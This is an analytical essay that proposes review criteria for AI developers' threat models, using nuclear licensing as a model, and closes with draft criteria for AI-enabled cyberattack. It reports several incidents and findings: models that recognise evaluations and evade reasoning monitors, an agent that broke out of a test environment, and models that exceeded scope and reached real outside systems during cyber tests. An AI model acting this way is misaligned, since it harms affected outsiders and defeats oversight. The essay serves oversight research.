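According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold for automated research at the time.

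Much of the disagreement was about whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. The public report said it had not yet. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, which put the central estimate just below two but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

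Anthropic's central estimate was only 0.03, or 1.5 per cent, below the threshold of two, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. Under the NRC's rule that uncertainty must be smaller than the margin, Anthropic could not have claimed to be below two. It would have had to find better evidence or act as though it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which is a fair argument for being below two, but a reviewer would want to see that argument beside the number.

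Readers of the public report could not have worked any of this out. They saw little of the evidence even after METR's longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The NRC also keeps commercial secrets out of its published evaluations, but its reviewers work for the public, so the public has less need to see the evidence itself.

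### The power to reject an analysis

METR's access has improved since the October review. Akinai (2026) reported in a Japanese news article that Anthropic had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team has, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Amodei had promised this kind of access in September, comparing it to the way regulators place supervisors inside banks.

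In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

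METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it doesn't simply approve what it is shown. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. The NRC can refuse a licence, as it did with Oklo, but METR can only publish its objections, and Anthropic can release the model anyway. More staff or stricter rules on conflicts of interest would make METR's opinion more reliable, but would not give it the power to stop a release.

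### Capability thresholds and marginal risk as substitutes

Established risk management sets criteria at the start. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., April 2026), a survey, follows the stages in the main international standards. An organisation first decides what it is trying to protect and how much risk it will accept. One example the survey gives of a safety goal is that no single failure should cause loss of life. The organisation then identifies the risks, analyses them, and compares the results with its criteria.

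The survey found that methods for anticipating misuse of advanced AI are still immature, especially because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways someone could misuse their systems. The survey also describes a lack of stable scientific consensus, which makes it hard to agree on a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

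Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. These are more practical because a company can test what a model is able to do but can't easily measure the chance that someone will use it to kill a thousand people. But capability is only one part of the risk. A similar nuclear rule would require stronger containment above a certain reactor power. Power is easy to measure and strongly affects how much harm a reactor could cause, but the dose to the public also depends on the containment, the weather and how far away people live. The NRC therefore also limits the dose.

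The other common substitute is marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. If a model only repeats what is in a library book, withholding it achieves little. The result depends heavily on what the company compares the model with. OpenAI's 2025 framework used the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, as the baseline for its biological threshold. If a company instead compares each new model with its competitors' latest models, the baseline rises whenever somebody releases a more dangerous one. OpenAI's framework also allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones, as long as relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

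Small increases in risk add up. Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 1 per cent a year, and each new model raises it by a tenth compared with the models already on the market. Every company could truthfully describe its own contribution as modest, but after ten releases the chance would be about 2.6 per cent a year.

Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC usually looks at a plant's total risk as well as the increase from each change. An AI developer can't work out the total risk from AI on its own, because much of it comes from other companies' models. Someone would have to keep an estimate for the whole industry, and no regulator now has that job.

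### Instructions for reviewers

No government appears to have published anything like the Standard Review Plan for these documents. The EU comes closest, with a Code that sets out what companies should put in the reports they send to the AI Office, much as Regulatory Guide 1.70 does for a safety analysis report. But the EU appears to have no matching guidance on how the office's staff should decide whether a set of scenarios is "appropriate" or whether a company has drawn its risk tiers in the right place.

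Developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but the law does not require the office to approve or reject the summaries. New York's new office will have to assess developers from January with no published criteria to start from. METR's headings from March are perhaps the closest thing to a review plan that anyone has yet used on a real risk report.

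## The argument for explicit criteria in AI threat model review

An AI developer that had METR's headings in advance would know which topics the reviewer meant to cover, but not what the reviewer would accept. An applicant to the NRC knows both. The argument for giving AI developers the same information has five premises:

1. Reviewers can list the classes of harmful scenario well enough to check whether a threat model is complete.
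2. Some measurable quantity rises and falls with the harm.
3. Reviewers can confirm that the methods for measuring it work.
4. Criteria stay valid long enough for people to use them.
5. The reviewer can see the evidence and has the authority to refuse.

If all five hold, reviewers could judge a threat model much as NRC staff judge a safety analysis report. Some may hold only in part, and how much that matters depends on the kind of criterion. A numerical criterion, such as the 2,200°F limit for fuel cladding, limits the result. A criterion on the quality of the analysis governs how the applicant reaches the result, as does the NRC's call for a systematic search for initiating events.

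### What the main proposals would settle in advance

A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares risk thresholds with limits that are easier to apply to AI. The EU AI Act uses a compute threshold, which places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Anyone with the training records can check that number, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Capability is a better guide but harder to measure. An estimate of the risk itself would be the best guide, but these estimates are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision.

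Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds indirectly. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, model the routes from its AI system to the harm, and work out the capability at which the risk would become too high. It would then test for that capability. This would give capability thresholds the stated connection to harm that they now mostly lack. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the acceptable level, because setting it means weighing harms against benefits and deciding how much to spend on precautions. They also warn that a company with a risk limit to meet has a reason to produce low estimates of its risk.

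Advocates of "affirmative safety" care most about the burden of proof. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal by Akash Wasil and colleagues that would require developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below limits set beforehand. An inconclusive test would then count against the developer, who could otherwise treat a lack of bad results as a reason to go ahead.

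*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that regulators first require developers to follow broad safety principles and supervise them closely, then move towards specific rules as good practice becomes clearer. The history of the Standard Review Plan supports this order, since the plan recorded what reviewers had learned from well over a decade of licensing reactors one at a time.

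Supporters of safety cases would leave most of the method to the developer. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) list four components of a safety case: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. A developer that reported its model was below a capability threshold would also have to argue that models below the threshold are safe enough to release. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

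Feakins and colleagues accept the idea but criticize how AI researchers have carried it out. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Some researchers also propose a separate safety case for each stage of training, which Feakins and colleagues think would hide problems that arise between stages. They also object to a suggestion that successful arguments could later become fixed standards, because safety cases belong to a tradition of regulating by goals.

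That last objection is weaker against criteria like the NRC's, because applicants can depart from them. Applicants could still get into the habit of complying, though, because they often find it cheaper than departing from a criterion.

These proposals are mostly compatible. A safety case could argue that a system meets a risk threshold, with the burden of proof on the developer, under rules that become more specific over time. Supporters of the proposals disagree mainly about how much anyone knows now, and the premises are a way to test that.

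### Premise 1: reviewers can list the harmful scenarios

The many ways an AI system could contribute to a disaster fall into a smaller number of main classes, just as a long list of equipment failures reduces to seven ways of disturbing a reactor's operation. European and Californian law already name several classes, and Ziosi and colleagues found a growing number of systematic lists of AI harms. A reviewer with such a list could notice that a developer had considered misuse by outsiders through the public website, but not by employees or by thieves who copy the model and remove its safeguards.

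However, the NRC's accident list covers failures, errors and natural hazards, and leaves out deliberate attack. Many AI threat models are about people who intend harm, and some are about a system that works against its developer. A frequency means much less in these cases. In the earlier example of a plant with two emergency generators, both fail by chance once in 2,500 attempts, but that figure doesn't account for a saboteur who disables both to cause a blackout.

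The NRC deals with attackers under a separate rule, 10 CFR 73.1, which defines a "design basis threat", the attackers a plant's security must be able to defeat. They may come in several teams, have military-style training, automatic weapons and explosives, and be willing to die. They may have help from an employee, use vehicle bombs on land or water, or attack the plant's computers. The rule specifies the attackers' resources but gives no probabilities. NRC inspectors test the defences with mock attacks.

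The threat description also leaves out some attacks. Under 10 CFR 50.13, a plant's design does not have to protect against an attack by an enemy of the United States. When the NRC revised the design basis threat in 2007, it left out attacks from the air because it considered defending against them the government's job. The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in *Public Citizen v. NRC*. The NRC later required designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large airliner, but it did so under a separate rule.

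This is a better model for AI misuse than the accident list. A criterion could specify an attacker's skill, money, time and access, and require the developer to show that its safeguards would hold against that attacker. The reviewer would not need to know how many such attackers exist. Somebody would still have to decide which attackers are too capable for a company to be responsible for stopping, which is partly a political decision.

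Copying the nuclear rule also has two drawbacks. First, the NRC publishes only a general description of the attackers and keeps details such as their number secret, because a real attacker could use them to decide how large a force to bring. Criteria for AI safeguards might need a restricted part for the same reason, so the public could check less of them. Second, a description written for AI would go out of date. A group of a given size with given weapons can do about as much damage to a concrete building this year as last year, but a person with fixed skills can do more each time AI tools improve. If the adversary is the AI system itself, its resources change with every new model.

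Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers have usually kept safety cases and security cases apart, despite attempts to combine them. AI developers would have trouble keeping them apart. A model that helps an attacker because of a flaw in its training is both a safety failure and a security failure, so the reviewer would need people who understand safety and security.

A reviewer can check whether a threat model covers the known classes and whether the developer searched properly for others, though no list in either field can be shown to be complete. Ziosi and colleagues describe the risk register, the usual record of such a search, which should give the assumptions behind the list, how the organisation found each risk, and what has changed since the last version. Oklo's application lacked an equivalent account of how the company had looked for its worst accident.

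### Premise 2: some measurable quantity tracks the harm

For a reactor, the quantity is radiation dose. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the probability of a disaster of a given size. Buhl and colleagues give a sample objective that the chance of a system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million a year. The review plan uses about the same frequency for hazards such as aircraft crashes, for which analysts have long accident records. Supporting the AI figure from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would require about 30 million years of operation without such an event.

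Developers therefore look for something they can measure now. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes modern AI as mostly a way of harnessing one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data.

A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. Let p₁ to p_N be the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next. Then

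loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss and perplexity. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss on OpenAI's test text reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

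He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a stated milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be.

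The best reason to use such a general measure is that it does not depend on a complete list of threats. Tests for specific dangers can miss an ability that nobody thought to test for. A limit on general ability might still stop a model with that ability, just as the NRC's large assumed release gives some protection against unlisted accidents.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss figures, and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But he saw three problems with using it as a limit.

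The measure covers only that first stage, called pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and it can improve greatly without any change in its pretraining loss. Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's models. The scores below come from Anthropic's combined measure of capability, as reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) and in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

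| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Starting point for comparison | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan's next objection was that companies could easily game the measure by changing how they train a model so that its loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. If an applicant reports a falsely low cladding temperature, a reviewer can find the error by repeating the calculation. Repeating the loss measurement would not expose a company that had trained its model to predict badly, because the company could report the loss truthfully.

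He also thought a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen criterion could therefore increase the risk it was meant to limit.

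A more basic problem is that perplexity per token is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 1,000 on the same passage. If one divides it into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this. Companies would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on, but OpenAI's test text comes from its own private code.

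Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, discuss a different limit, on the computing power a company uses to make its models more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies reframe their activities to avoid it, and that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to apply. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that matters. Perplexity is fairly easy to apply once companies agree on the text and the units, but it is also easy to get around.

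Kaplan's remedy was to track several measures together: loss, a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company would find it harder to make all of these look low at once. Pachocki had also written of "other measurements", so the two disagree less than it first appears.

Even a perfect measure of ability would not measure harm. Cladding temperature is also only a proxy for harm, but experiments link it to brittle metal, and further calculations link broken fuel to a radiation dose. Nobody has linked perplexity to the chance of an attack in a comparable way. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds are a poor fit for harms that a model's performance does not reveal, such as violations of basic rights. This premise is therefore weak for AI risk as a whole, but stronger for a single step in a single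 threat model, such as whether a model's help lets beginners complete a laboratory task they otherwise fail.

### Premise 3: reviewers can validate the measurements

Some methods can be tested on cases with a known answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, while the others could also study its internal workings and training data. Such experiments test an auditing method roughly as a heated test rig tests an accident code. They also share the rig's weakness, since a flaw that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

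An AI model, unlike a test rig, might change its behaviour because it is being watched. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed several models a mix of test and real conversations. Across random pairs of one test and one real conversation, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for humans.

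Newer models appear to be better at this. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In a passage of his proposal that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki says he expects models to become more aware of both testing and training.

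If testers run 1,000 trials and see no dangerous behaviour, they can be 95 per cent confident that the model would misbehave in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of similar situations. But if the model recognised 900 of the trials as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit rises to about 3 per cent. If it recognised all of them, testers cannot set a limit. Running more of the same trials does not help, just as running an accident code more times does not correct an error in the code.

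Researchers can sometimes measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In 2025, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that seemed to go with recognising a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some trials. Developers can also compare test results with records of real use, but only after release. A criterion could require one of these checks and require the reviewer to give little weight to good behaviour in trials that the model had probably recognised as tests. The NRC already uses conservative assumptions of this kind. However, this approach would depend on a method for detecting recognition, and that method would need validating.

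In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure. When a model completes nearly every task in a test, its score gives a minimum for its ability but no maximum. A reviewer can use such a score to show that a model has crossed a threshold, but not that it is safely below one.

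A convincing demonstration that a model can do something dangerous therefore needs little further support, but evidence that it cannot or would not do so is much harder to confirm. Developers need the second kind of evidence when they want to release a model.

### Premise 4: criteria stay valid long enough to be useful

The NRC's limit on cladding oxidation remained law long after research had shown its weakness, and nuclear fuel changes slowly compared with AI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the figures OpenAI published for its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

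The loss of OpenAI's models would take about 11 months to fall through Pachocki's window, from 0.70 to 0.68, at the older rate, and about seven weeks at the newer one. In the 18 months that the NRC now has to decide on a new reactor, the loss would fall as far at the newer rate as it would in more than ten years at the older one. These comparisons come from one company's models on one set of text, and the faster trend covers less than a year, so it may not last. But even if progress slowed by half, a numerical limit on a test score could be out of date before a regulator had finished consulting on it.

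One reply is that a criterion can state when it expires. The sample safety case from Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts that people use with a model, and for a certain amount of extra training. Once developments exceed that allowance, the developer must prepare a new case. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. The level that triggers a report would be well below the level that stops the project, which would leave time to respond.

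Some criteria also last longer than others. The NRC has kept its 25 rem reference dose since 1962, though the methods for calculating the dose have changed several times. The number has lasted because it describes the harm to a person rather than the design of a plant. A limit on deaths, or a rule that developers must disclose every round of testing, could probably outlast many generations of AI models, but a pass mark on a particular benchmark probably could not. People who want principles first can fairly argue from this that numbers belong in guidance that a regulator can revise within weeks, not in legislation. But if the guidance changes every few weeks, developers lose some of the predictability that made published criteria attractive.

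### Premise 5: the reviewer has access and can refuse

A government could give a reviewer of AI these powers, and the EU's AI Office already has some of them. Some companies are also voluntarily giving outsiders more access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations the kind of access that METR's staff now have. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of AI research that AI performs.

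A company can still withdraw access that it has granted, and access alone is not enough. In its November study of Anthropic, METR noted that much of the evidence it saw but could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to put it together. More documents might not have resolved this uncertainty, but an agreed rule for what to conclude from ambiguous evidence might have, which is an argument for criteria as well as access.

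Few proposals fully address the power to refuse. Altman and Brockman explained why shared rules are necessary, but not who would check that companies respected the common limits or what would happen if a company didn't. Constantin reports OpenAI's account of an AI agent that broke out of a restricted test environment. The company says it responded in September by pausing the training and testing of its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". If a company expects its rivals to continue while it pauses, it has a reason to conclude that it has met every criterion.

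Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models. Developers would have to present an affirmative safety case at each checkpoint. That would satisfy the premise, but the proposal is for a single project under government control, whereas the United States has several competing private companies.

This premise may also be unnecessary, because criteria could be useful even to a reviewer who cannot refuse anything. A board of directors, an insurer or a court could act if a developer's estimate failed a published rule on uncertainty, as Anthropic's estimate of its research speed would have failed the NRC's rule. Without authority behind them, though, criteria can only inform other people's decisions. They would also mostly affect companies that care about their reputation for safety.

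### Doubts about the nuclear comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and listed the objections to doing so. AI has uses throughout the economy. It is software, which is hard to detect and monitor. Private companies lead its development, it changes quickly and unpredictably, and people disagree about how dangerous it is.

Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ a great deal. It can supply concepts, show which policies would fail, and make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it only partly covers acceptance criteria, because having AI reviewers adopt the NRC's methods would be a direct transfer. Hatz accepts that direct transfers require the technologies to be more alike.

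Some of the objections matter less here because they are mainly about weapons and treaties. Private companies own most American power reactors and apply for the licences, so private control of AI is not an obstacle in itself. An AI developer applying for approval would have no reason to hide that its model exists, though it might hide what the model can do.

A more serious objection is that AI has so many uses. A safety analysis report describes one design, often at one site, run by trained staff under fixed limits. An AI company may release a model to hundreds of millions of people who can connect it to almost anything. A safety case for such a release would have to cover so much that many of its assumptions would be guesses. If the company publishes the model for anyone to download, it cannot require changes afterwards, whereas the NRC can require changes to a plant.

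Disagreement about the danger is also a problem. The NRC's numbers rest on decades of research into how radiation affects people, and even so, the effects of low doses are still disputed. The nuclear record is also hard to learn from because, as Toby Ord has noted, nobody can directly observe what would have happened otherwise. American reactors have had few serious accidents, but nobody knows how many they would have had over the past fifty years without the review plan's criteria.

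### Which premises each kind of criterion needs

The objections do most damage to numerical criteria.

| Premise | Numerical limit on the result | Criterion on the quality of the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios can be listed | The list must include the important ones, because a low figure for one threat is no evidence about another | The reviewer needs a minimum list and a way to judge the developer's search |
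| A quantity tracks the harm | Necessary | Not necessary, though the developer must explain any measure it uses |
| Methods can be validated | Necessary, with a known margin of error | The developer must show what its tests could have missed |
| Criteria stay valid | Needs frequent revision if tied to a test score | Can usually last through several generations of models |
| Access and authority | The reviewer must be able to check the figure and refuse | The reviewer needs wider access, including to discarded tests and internal disagreements, and must be able to refuse |

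A reviewer could apply criteria on the quality of the analysis now. These criteria might require a developer to explain how it searched for threats, test a model with its tendency to refuse switched off, or report how often the model seemed to recognise a test. None of these requires knowing the probability of a disaster. Koessler and colleagues favour numerical risk limits, but their position is compatible with this approach because they would not yet let those limits decide a case alone.

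Reviewers apply criteria that require judgment less consistently than numerical ones. Two reviewers who agree that 1.97 is less than two may still disagree on whether a search was thorough. The NRC reduces this problem with examples from past reviews, which reviewers of AI threat models would have to build up.

Criteria of this kind can also reward good paperwork. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that only confirm what the organisation has already decided. A developer could describe its methods clearly, disclose every failed test, and still want to release a model that helps people make weapons. Someone would still have to decide whether that risk is acceptable, because a criterion on the quality of the analysis cannot settle it.

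## A worked example: draft criteria for one AI threat model

Cyberattack is a good threat to try such criteria on because attacks are common enough for police forces and security companies to keep records of them, and researchers have already tried to calculate how much AI adds to the damage. The draft criteria below are an illustration, and no regulator or company has adopted them. They follow the format of a section of the Standard Review Plan and leave out how any attack works.

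### A quantitative model of AI-enabled cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that capability thresholds do not measure the risk itself, so nobody can tell whether a developer's safeguards are enough. The group, led from the nonprofit SaferAI, modeled nine kinds of attack, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a general method. The attackers range from amateurs to the most capable state agencies.

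For each kind of attack,

expected damage per year = A × F × P × D

where A is the number of attackers, F is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage in dollars from a successful attack. An attempt succeeds only if every necessary step does, so P is the product of the chances for the separate steps.

Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, an attack has five steps with a 50 per cent chance of success at each, and a successful attack does $1 million of damage. The probability that an attempt succeeds, P, is then about 0.031, and the expected damage is about $31 million a year. If AI raises the chance of success at one step from 50 to 80 per cent, expected damage rises to $50 million a year. If AI also makes the attack easy enough to attract 50 more groups, it rises to $75 million. A test of the AI's skill at that one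 step would reveal only the first increase.

The formula also shows which tests matter most. An AI system that raises attackers' success rate at one step from 5 to 50 per cent increases the expected damage tenfold, while one that raises it from 90 to 100 per cent increases the damage by only about 11 per cent.

Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk from attackers with little or no help from AI, mostly using records from before attackers widely used it. To estimate how each factor would change as AI improved, they measured AI ability with two sets of 40 tasks: Cybench, which consists of competition exercises, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. For one of the nine attacks, nine security experts estimated the effect of an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty, discussed their differences, and estimated again. The researchers also had language models play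 the part of experts to cover all nine attacks, and a human expert checked those figures for implausible values. They then combined the estimates by drawing random values many times, much as analysts do for a loss of coolant.

This reliance on expert opinion has a nuclear precedent. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the NRC uses expert estimates in its work on nuclear plant risks.

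In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the risk. The risk rose further if AI could reliably do every task in the two sets. No single factor explained most of the increase, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. The seven-out-of-nine result is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because the researchers had left out attacks where they expected AI to make no real difference.

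The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success at a step. They also disagreed more as the tasks became harder. The language models gave lower estimates of the total risk than the human experts and were more confident, especially about highly capable AI. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but a developer that used only the language models' estimates would probably report a lower risk.

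Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Neither set of tasks tests the ability to deceive people, which some of the attacks depend on. The models also assume that attackers have full use of an AI system's dangerous abilities. This assumption is conservative, but it means the results do not show how much a developer's safeguards reduce the risk. The tasks may also soon stop being a useful measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, solved about 20 per cent of Cybench, and Claude 4.5 solved about 60 per cent later that year.

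With better estimates, a regulator could set a numerical limit. Koessler and colleagues give a possible form: the chance that criminals use an AI system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. They add that someone must first decide which scenarios the limit covers.

### Draft areas of review

The draft covers a developer's analysis of how its AI system could contribute to unauthorised access or damage to a computer system. A computer security specialist leads the review, and a specialist in testing AI behaviour assists. They examine the threat model, test and incident records, the safeguard configuration, and any other document the developer cites to cover something the threat model leaves out.

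The one general requirement is that the developer must identify the credible ways its system could contribute to serious harm of this kind, and show that its evidence supports its conclusions about them. Reviewers would have to take this requirement from a law or an agreement with the developer.

### Draft acceptance criteria

Testing matters for an AI system much as refuelling does for a reactor, because testers often switch off safeguards to see what a model can do. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests with some safeguards off. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

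Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access while testing Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations. The first criterion therefore covers the setting as well as the actor.

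| What the analysis must contain | What would count as acceptable | How a reviewer would check it | Published support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors and settings: who or what could cause the harm, and where | The list includes outside attackers, customers, employees, thieves with a copy of the model, and the AI system itself acting without a harmful instruction. It covers public use, internal use, and testing by the developer or others. The developer justifies each exclusion and names any document that covers it | Write a separate list first, compare the two, and read the documents named | Ziosi and colleagues on looking beyond intended use; NRC on searching for initiating events |
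| Steps from capability to harm | The analysis follows each scenario from the first use of the AI system to the final harm, with evidence for what the system adds at each step | Have an outside specialist follow the sequence and look for missing steps | Murray and colleagues on steps; NRC on describing the sequence of events |
| Limiting cases | For each measure of harm, the developer analyses the worst case for skilled attackers, for unskilled attackers, and for the AI system acting alone | Change one assumption at a time and see whether another case becomes worse | NRC on limiting cases; Murray and colleagues on differences between attackers |
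| Test methods | Testers remove refusals, fix the number of attempts in advance and disclose every round. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of attempts succeed, they need at least 59 independent attempts with no success. At least one test has no permitted solution | Compare the results with the full log of runs, and repeat a sample | Wilks on the number of attempts; Anthropic on the lack of a test with no permitted solution |
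| Safeguards credited | The developer counts a safeguard only in settings where it is on, and states how long it takes to act. The conclusion still holds if the most important safeguard fails, along with any others that the same cause would disable | Inspect the configuration and replay past incidents | NRC on single failures and delay times; Anthropic on replaying incidents |
| Uncertainty | The developer gives a range for each estimate, explains disagreements between experts, and shows that its conclusion holds at the unfavourable end | Recalculate with the most pessimistic expert's figures | Murray and colleagues on ranges; Koessler and colleagues on unreliable estimates |
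| Conditions that reopen the analysis | They include a new model, a new setting, the loss of a safeguard, and any unauthorised effect on an outside system, however small. The developer revises the analysis within 30 days | Compare the incident log with the dates of revisions | Buhl and colleagues on when a safety case expires; 10 CFR 50.46 on reporting significant errors within 30 days |

Two of the seven criteria could include numbers now.

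| Criterion | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Actors and settings | Procedural only | The number of entries on a list does not show whether the important ones are there |
| Steps from capability to harm | Numerical with further research | Experts can estimate the chance of success at each step, but few experiments have tested their estimates |
| Limiting cases | Procedural only | No fixed ranking shows which attackers gain most from AI |
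| Test methods | Numerical now | The arithmetic of sampling is the same for any threat, though it covers only the kinds of attempt that testers made |
| Safeguards credited | Procedural only | A measured failure rate may not hold against an attacker who looks for weaknesses |
| Uncertainty | Numerical with further research | A limit on added risk needs estimates reliable enough to compare with it |
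| Conditions that reopen the analysis | Numerical now | A reviewer can check a deadline, although 30 days is a choice rather than a scientific result |

The rule on failed safeguards could matter in practice. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents it had disclosed. New monitors that can block an action as it happens caught them reliably. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the most serious one, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the model was in a simulation. The same reasoning could mislead any two monitors that read it, so the draft counts their failures as one.

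The delay before a safeguard responds also matters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. A search of old transcripts can find the same attempt weeks later, which helps with the next model but is too late to help the people already affected. Nuclear applicants have to list the longest expected delay for each protective function they rely on, and AI developers could do the same.

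### Draft review procedures

1. Check that the analysis contains all seven items. If one is missing, return the analysis before starting the technical review.
2. Write a short list of actors and settings before reading the developer's list, so that its choices do not limit the search.
3. Choose at least one limiting case and follow it from beginning to end with a specialist who did not work on the analysis.
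4. Obtain the log of every test run, including abandoned ones, and repeat a sample on the version of the system under review.
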